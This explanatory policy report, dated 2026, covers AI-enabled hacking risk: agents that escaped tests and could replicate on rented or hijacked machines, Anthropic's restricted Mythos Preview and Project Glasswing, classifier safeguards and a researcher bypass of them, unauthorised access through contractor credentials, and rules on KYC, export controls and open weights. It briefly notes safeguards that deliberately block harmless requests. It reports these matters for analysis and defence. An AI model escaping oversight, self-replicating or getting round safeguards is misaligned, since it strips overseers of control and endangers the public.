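Agents did sometimes get out of tests. After one such incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found four cases, all in security tests from the same outside partner, and no others as severe. That is reassuring about Anthropic's own tests, but the scan couldn't detect an open-weight agent on a criminal's server.

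If 100,000 agents were running, someone would probably have noticed. With one agent on each rented GPU, they would need about $1.75 billion a year, nearly nine times the income in the reconstruction of METR's estimate. Even with ten agents to a GPU, they would need $175 million a year. Stolen processors could replace some of that spending, but thefts on that scale would leave many victims, and investigators have found agents in much smaller operations. A few hundred quiet agents could plausibly have escaped notice.

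The forecast's growth rate wasn't the problem. If 100 agents had started at the beginning of July, they would have had to double about every two weeks to reach 100,000 by mid-November. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect a replicator on cheap household devices to double within days once small models are good enough. The Korea Times notes that even that rate would be slower than some ordinary malware.

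Ånestrand seems mistaken in assuming, for the timeline, that many people with money and a capable model would launch agents they couldn't recall. The criminals and spies known to have used agents have kept them under control, probably because they would gain little from copies they couldn't stop.

The proportions are harder to judge because there is no population to count. Most known attack agents are used for money or espionage, as Ånestrand expected, but the public record contains far fewer than 3,000 agents meant to cause destruction.

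### Identity checks for rented processors

AI agents that rent their processors need someone to rent from, so the obvious defence is to make cloud companies check who their customers are, as banks must. This is called "know your customer", or KYC.

The United States has proposed such a rule but, as far as is publicly known, has not finalized it. In January 2024, the Commerce Department published a draft covering companies that rent out servers, storage and networks. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the draft would require American providers and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers. Providers would also have to report any deal with a foreigner that could lead to the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious use.

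Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) traces the draft's legal basis to President Biden's executive order on AI and a 2021 order on malicious cyber activity. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, but the 2021 order remained. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a record in the AGORA database of AI laws, listed the rule as not enacted when the database's editors collected the text in March 2025. In 2026, *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, by the identity-checking company VOVE ID, still described the final version as pending. That version would give providers a year to comply.

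VOVE ID adds that by January 2026 the Commerce Department had attached customer checks to its export licences for advanced AI chips. Those checks apply when a company ships chips abroad, so they do little to screen someone who rents a server in the United States.

Even the finished rule would only partly address this threat. It would usefully make foreign backers give a name, but its reporting duty covers training, and an agent usually runs a model that somebody else has already trained. American backers would only have to show that they weren't foreign. Backers could also use a provider in another country, and some small GPU rental services ask for hardly any identification.

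Providers may not want to look closely either. In Ånestrand's fictional timeline, governments eventually demand strict checks, and cloud companies profiting from rogue agents oppose the checks. One provider realises that a highly capable AI may be using its machines. Reporting this would probably lead to confiscation without compensation, so the provider, or one of its employees, copies the weights and sells access. Real providers would face the same incentive. A rule that paid or protected providers who reported such customers might work better than one that only punished providers.

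The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues against broad identity rules for AI because regulators would struggle to separate dangerous security work from routine work, and honest companies might give up security research to avoid scrutiny. The institute would first try heavier penalties, more money for investigators and better security practice. Its objection is strong against rules that make AI companies monitor what ordinary customers ask a model, but weaker against a rule for people who rent hundreds of powerful GPUs. There are fewer of these customers, and the provider can see the size of their orders without reading their data.

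Criminals can also pass a check with someone else's identity documents. In September 2026, a seller on a crime forum advertised more than 170 million of them, according to Arlazarov's *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC*. Arlazarov, who runs an identity-software company, argues that companies should store as little of this data as possible, since every new collection is another target. This is a problem for anyone who wants more identity checks, because the checks can supply the documents that help people evade them.

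Some AI companies already check identities without a law requiring it. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for a few kinds of use, in which a customer shows an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Copies and scans aren't accepted, so a stolen image of an ID isn't enough by itself. These checks only protect access to Claude, so they don't affect someone who rents a bare server and installs an open-weight model.

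### Payment controls

Defenders can also intervene when agents try to spend stolen money. Preventing every fraud is hard, but the agents must still find someone who will accept the money as payment for processors. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can freeze accounts, and cloud companies can refuse payments they can't trace.

In a survey by the identity company Regula, 44 percent of cryptocurrency firms reported AI-assisted or automated activity by customers going through identity checks, compared with 31 percent of firms in other industries, according to Biometric Update's *Crypto pushes identity beyond KYC and into the transaction*. Regula sells products for dealing with such activity, and one of its executives said that an AI agent may be acting for a legitimate customer. An exchange that blocked every automated applicant would therefore turn away honest people too.

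Payment controls would work best against a population of agents like the one METR estimates, which needs millions of dollars a month. They would hardly affect a backer who pays for ten agents out of savings, and they don't stop agents that use stolen access or hijacked machines, because those agents never pay for what they use.

### Court-ordered takedowns

To stop agents running on hijacked machines, the authorities would have to clean or disconnect those machines. They have done this with ordinary botnets for years, and in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat of AI botnets less novel than it seems.

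Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state, used a network of hundreds of hijacked routers and other devices called KV-botnet. Many of the devices were so old that their makers no longer issued security updates. The technology blog XOOMAR describes four clusters in the network, including one that secretly relayed data and another that scanned for targets.

In December 2023, the FBI got a court's permission to send commands to infected routers in the United States. The commands deleted the malicious software and blocked the routers from contacting the rest of the network. The owners didn't have to do anything, which was important because most presumably didn't know their routers were infected. The US government announced the operation at the end of January 2024.

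Restarting a router removed the FBI's block and left the old flaw open. The security company Lumen saw the operators trying to rebuild within days of the FBI's action, though it judged that the main cluster had declined sharply. In November 2024, less than a year after the operation, another security company, SecurityScorecard, reported that the botnet was back. The operators had lost time and equipment to the FBI, but nobody had arrested them, and they still had plenty of unprotected routers to infect.

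A similar operation against AI agents would be harder. The FBI could use the same commands on every router because the routers ran the same malicious software, while Palisade's agents set up each new machine differently. An American court's order also doesn't cover machines in other countries, so investigators would need help from many governments at about the same time. But a machine that can run a capable model costs much more than an old router, so its owner is more likely to notice the intrusion, and to replace or repair the machine properly after a call from the FBI.

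## Claude Mythos Preview and the attempt to hold back a dangerous model

Identity checks, payment controls and takedowns only matter once a backer has a capable model. A developer can act earlier by not releasing the model publicly. Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. The model was so good at hacking that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, they were to use it to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

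### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.

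Anthropic worried more about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than about its ability to find them. A single flaw often gives an attacker only a small foothold, and a serious attack combines several. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that the model could turn flaws into footholds and join them into a complete attack, and they call this ability one of the main reasons for the restricted release. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's access to full control of the machine.

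Anthropic attributes these skills to the model's general strength at coding and reasoning. This problem is hard to avoid, because a company that improves a model's coding will probably improve its hacking ability too.

Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it, so outside tests of Anthropic's claims matter. In April, the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was better at cyberattacks than earlier models but couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. By late May, the institute had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. These results support Anthropic's claim of a large jump in ability, but they are weaker evidence that the model could have broken into a well-run bank.

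### Who got access

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to groups that maintain open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

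On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing defenders that way makes sense, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools, and only about 200 had them.

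### What the defenders fixed

An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Progress was much slower in open-source software. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, but far fewer serious flaws reached each successive step between the model's first report and a patch.

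| Step, as of 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security specialists checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They confirmed that it was also serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported a serious flaw to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers patched it | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that went to maintainers without a specialist's check, at the maintainers' request.)

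The model was right about most of these flaws, so the delay came from the human work of fixing them. A maintainer, often a volunteer, has to understand the report, then write and test a patch. This took two weeks on average for a serious flaw, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of these figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Some of this secrecy has a good reason, because security researchers normally wait 90 days before describing a flaw in public so that attackers don't learn of it before users are safe. Anthropic also published hashes of many findings, and these short codes will later let anyone check that it had the details in April.

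The 90-day wait can't explain why so few flaws were fixed later, though. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, or 0.8 percent of everything listed. The percentage is a little unfair, because the ledger seems to include minor flaws and unchecked findings. But another 2,096 flaws had reached maintainers without a confirmed fix. If maintainers kept fixing about 40 a month, those alone would take more than four years. Anthropic thinks such counts miss some patches, since maintainers don't always announce them.

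Companies can repair their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic began selling its Claude Security tool, customers used the weaker, public Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Glasswing's main limit was therefore the number of people available to make repairs, and a shortage of them makes a head start less useful to defenders.

### Outsiders who got in

The restriction failed almost at once, though on a small scale. According to Fortune (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, a private online group had been using Mythos Preview since its release. The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. It worked out where to find the model partly from information that hackers had stolen from Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI.

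The group almost certainly had access to Mythos Preview, since it showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. It reportedly didn't use the model for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

This was a mild failure, because the group could use the model but never had its weights. Anthropic could end the access once it found out, but it seems to have learned of the group about two weeks late, and from reporters. A spy agency with the same credentials would have had no reason to talk to Bloomberg, so its access might have gone unnoticed for longer.

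### Fable 5 and the public release

Anthropic said in April that it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it eventually wanted to release models of the same class once it had better safeguards. It released one, Claude Fable 5, nine weeks later on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 and a restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, share the same underlying model but have different safeguards.

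| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it to about 50 partners | 0 |
| 22 April | News of the outsiders' access had spread | 15 |
| 2 June | Anthropic added about 150 organisations | 56 |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public | 63 |
| 12 June | The US government restricted both new models, and Anthropic switched them off | 66 |
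| 1 July | Fable 5 returned | 85 |
| 6 October | Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to security professionals who qualify | 182 |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a pause on releasing new frontier models | 237 |

The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that read each request and answer and block anything that looks like dangerous hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well. An attacker who gets past them by phrasing a request slightly better will then usually get only a harmless answer that they should have allowed. Blocked requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

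This caution annoyed honest users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in the first days even the question "What is protein?" led to a downgrade. It says the filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards that made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the demonstration. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that stops the Amazon method in over 99 percent of cases, but it blocks ordinary programming work more often.

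Anthropic was judging its own product, but its argument is sound if the tests are right. A way around the safeguards adds little danger if it only unlocks something attackers can already get elsewhere. Anthropic proposed scoring every bypass on whether it gives attackers anything new, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. By the end of June, nobody had found a "universal" bypass for Fable 5, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

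Anthropic withheld the model from the public for only 63 days. It was able to restrict the model's hacking skills for longer because it ran Fable 5 on its own machines and could keep the classifiers in place.

### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones). Its classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring.

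Amodei gave no end date for the release pause. The six-week delay that made headlines is separate. It postpones the start of the first stage of training for Anthropic's next model from November to January, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to set up computers that better protect model weights from theft.

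The pause is meant to give Anthropic time to build better filters. Unlike Glasswing, it came with no list of defenders who would get the new models first. Both measures have the weakness of binding only Anthropic. Amodei replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that good practice spreads, because job candidates and customers reward a careful company and its rivals then copy it. He still wants laws that would restrain everyone. He opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

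The financial cost seems bearable so far. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though one day's trading is weak evidence of what a long pause would cost.

### How a withheld ability gets out

There are four ways in which an ability that one company has built can reach people the company didn't choose.

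The simplest way for a model to spread is open release, in which the developer publishes the weights. Someone else can also leak them. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the files on the forum 4chan, where anyone could download them. Meta had screened the applicants, but it couldn't control what they did with the files. In July 2023, it released the next version, Llama 2, openly.

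A thief who takes the weights would probably keep them secret. Fewer people would get the model than after a leak, but the developer and the defenders may not know that anyone has it. The Mythos Preview breach involved a contractor's login, which suggests that a thief might start with a developer's suppliers.

Distillation is a way to imitate a strong model without obtaining its weights. A company sends the strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model learns most about the subjects that the questions covered. By the summer of 2026, Chinese companies had been accused of taking American capabilities this way, and Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had introduced a bill to prevent it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*.

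A provider can make distillation harder by banning accounts that send suspiciously many questions, though a rival can open new ones. Restricting a model to 200 vetted organisations should work better, since it leaves few accounts to watch. Fable 5 is harder to protect because, although its classifiers withhold answers that would teach hacking directly, a rival could still learn from its ordinary programming. Anthropic believes Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from its skill at programming. If so, the rival's model might also gain some hacking skill, though how much is unknown.

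In 2026, a quicker route than any of these four was for another company to train an equally capable model. By the end of June, less than three months after Anthropic's announcement, the US government had asked OpenAI to give its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to DW. OpenAI had released a version of GPT-5.6 by the time of the Hugging Face break-in in July.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

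A useful measure of the lag is the number of months between the first closed model to reach a given level and the first open-weight model to match it. The most recent figure is Amodei's November 2026 estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a fair guide to the open-weight lag, but it is a competitor's judgement and isn't based on a published measurement.

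Taken literally, the estimate would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. In June, Anthropic had similarly forecast that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

Direct tests measure a gap in skill rather than in time. In the British and American governments' test in July, Kimi K3 got a little over halfway through a simulated attack that the best American systems nearly finished. The gap also depends on the task. Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to find, so there was no lag for flaws of that kind. The lag matters for the hardest work, such as combining several flaws into a complete attack.

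Once an open-weight model does catch up, whatever safety training it has had does not bind someone who holds the weights.

The value of the delay depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. Suppose they fix a constant share *f* of the remaining flaws every month. If attackers get a similar model after *T* months, a share (1 − *f*)^*T* of the flaws will be left. The values of *f* in the table are invented.

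| Share fixed each month | Left after 2 months | Left after 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 39% |
| 30% | 49% | 4% |

At the slower rate of repair, withholding a model for two months achieves little, and even after nine months attackers still have many vulnerabilities to exploit. If repair is three times as fast, nine months is enough to fix most of them. The Glasswing figures suggest that open-source maintainers work at close to the slower rate, or more slowly still, and that large companies may do better. Paying more people to repair open-source software might therefore do as much good as withholding a model for longer, and few people would object to it.

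### The dispute over open weights

Withholding a closed model delays the spread of its dangerous capabilities only until someone releases an open-weight model that matches them. Much of the debate is therefore about whether open-weight developers should hold back too.

Companies that favour open weights set out their case in the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, shared on 24 July 2026 in his first post on X. The letter followed reports that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which several signatories used. It argues that open weights give businesses cheaper access to AI, encourage innovation and keep AI providers competing with one another. The letter is more moderate than some of its critics suggest, since it doesn't call for every model to be open and would reserve the largest models for "genuine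 frontier problems".

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a more political argument at about the same time. He wrote that it seemed dangerous to believe AI is safe only if very few people control it.

Events around Mythos Preview give this side some good evidence. One company decided which organisations could search their software for flaws with the best tool available, and small firms and unpaid maintainers mostly had to wait. In June, a government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for every user worldwide on the same day. Nobody could have done that to a hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers. Outsiders can also check an open-weight model themselves, whereas Schneier had to take Anthropic's word about Glasswing.

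The main argument against publishing the model is still that publication is permanent. Anthropic could block the Amazon researchers' method within weeks, but not on copies held by other people. Anthropic's scoring scheme for bypasses shows how serious this is, because a published model without effective safeguards unlocks every kind of attack it is capable of, takes little effort to use and is easy to find. Only the first score, for how much the model adds to what attackers already have, is in doubt.

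The two sides should probably be arguing about how much a new open-weight model would add to the hacking ability already available. If it is no better at hacking than the models already on the internet, withholding it protects nobody, and defenders lose a useful tool. The first open-weight model to match Mythos Preview would be more dangerous, because thousands of the flaws it could find still have no patch. A developer could reasonably test for that level of skill, let defenders use the model first, and publish the weights some months later. This compromise requires developers in at least two countries to cooperate, and a Chinese company that gains customers by publishing early has little reason to wait.

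A US ban on Chinese models wouldn't solve this problem, because criminals would keep downloading them even after law-abiding American companies stopped using them.

### American rules on releasing models

On 2 June 2026, a week before Fable 5 came out, the US government issued an executive order on advanced AI and security. It invites developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Statement's *Tech Giant Anthropic Echoes Musk With Call for Global AI Pause* reports that the government would also help decide who counts as a trusted partner. The order sets up a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software flaws, and it prioritises prosecuting people who use AI for crime. Early access is voluntary, and no developer needs a licence to release a model.

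Ten days later the government used a much stronger power, export controls. After learning of the Amazon report, the Commerce Department applied them to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. In export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so the order covered foreigners living there, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the government's action an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

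The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. Its letter said that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The episode proved that the government can stop a closed model within hours, but it also showed that this power is blunt. If Anthropic's tests were right, the order cut off defenders everywhere over flaws that could also be found with Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that stayed available throughout.

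In September, the heads of the large AI companies signed an agreement with President Trump. They promised to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking others in unintended ways, according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion*. This agreement is also voluntary, and it mainly concerns accidents rather than deliberate attacks.

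Members of Congress have proposed further controls. The Frontier Act would let the government suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. A developer could shut down a model on its own machines but could not do so for weights it had already published, so the second act would have to either exempt open-weight models or effectively prohibit the most capable ones.

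### California, New York and the European Union

State laws mostly require large developers to disclose safety information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will also have to publish a framework, but must report incidents within 72 hours. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

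The European Union's AI Act goes further, at least as written. It covers companies that offer AI models in the EU wherever they are based, including China and the United States. But most of its obligations apply only to "high-risk" systems, meaning those used as safety parts in certain products or used in one of eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. An agent built for general use may not count as high-risk.

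*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious use. The accompanying Code of Practice is much more demanding. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models who sign it commit to extensive measures to prevent misuse and protect their systems against intruders. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's own requirements apply either way. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that regulators have the money and technical skill to supervise agents, and they note that the Act was written for systems that stay much the same after release. That assumption doesn't hold for a harness that its user rewrites every week.

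### Whom the rules reach

Nearly all of these rules apply to developers, and a developer is seldom the person who launches a hostile system.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Effect on a criminal | Effect on a foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Developers who volunteer | Prosecution, if police can find and arrest them | Almost none |
| US export controls | American developers and their customers | Little, if they use stolen access | Blocks lawful access to closed American models |
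| California and New York laws | Large frontier developers | None directly | None directly |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers that offer models in the EU | None directly | None directly, though foreign companies must comply |

The indirect effects can still be useful. If the Code of Practice leads a developer to guard its weights better, a foreign spy agency will have more trouble stealing them. If a developer has to report incidents quickly, other companies can look for the same attacker. Neither benefit applies to an attacker who has a downloaded model and a harness such as ARTEX, because that attacker needs nothing from a regulated company.

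Prosecution is the only measure in the table aimed at criminals themselves. It needs no new AI law, since breaking into computers is already illegal. The main obstacle is jurisdiction, because an American prosecutor can do little about an operator in China unless the Chinese authorities help.

Foreign governments are even harder to regulate. The EU's AI Act exempts AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't apply even to a member state's own cyber agents. Export controls can deny a rival state a normal customer account, but the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign gained access to Claude even though Anthropic didn't sell its models in China. Being refused an account would mostly lead such a group to use somebody else's or an open-weight model.
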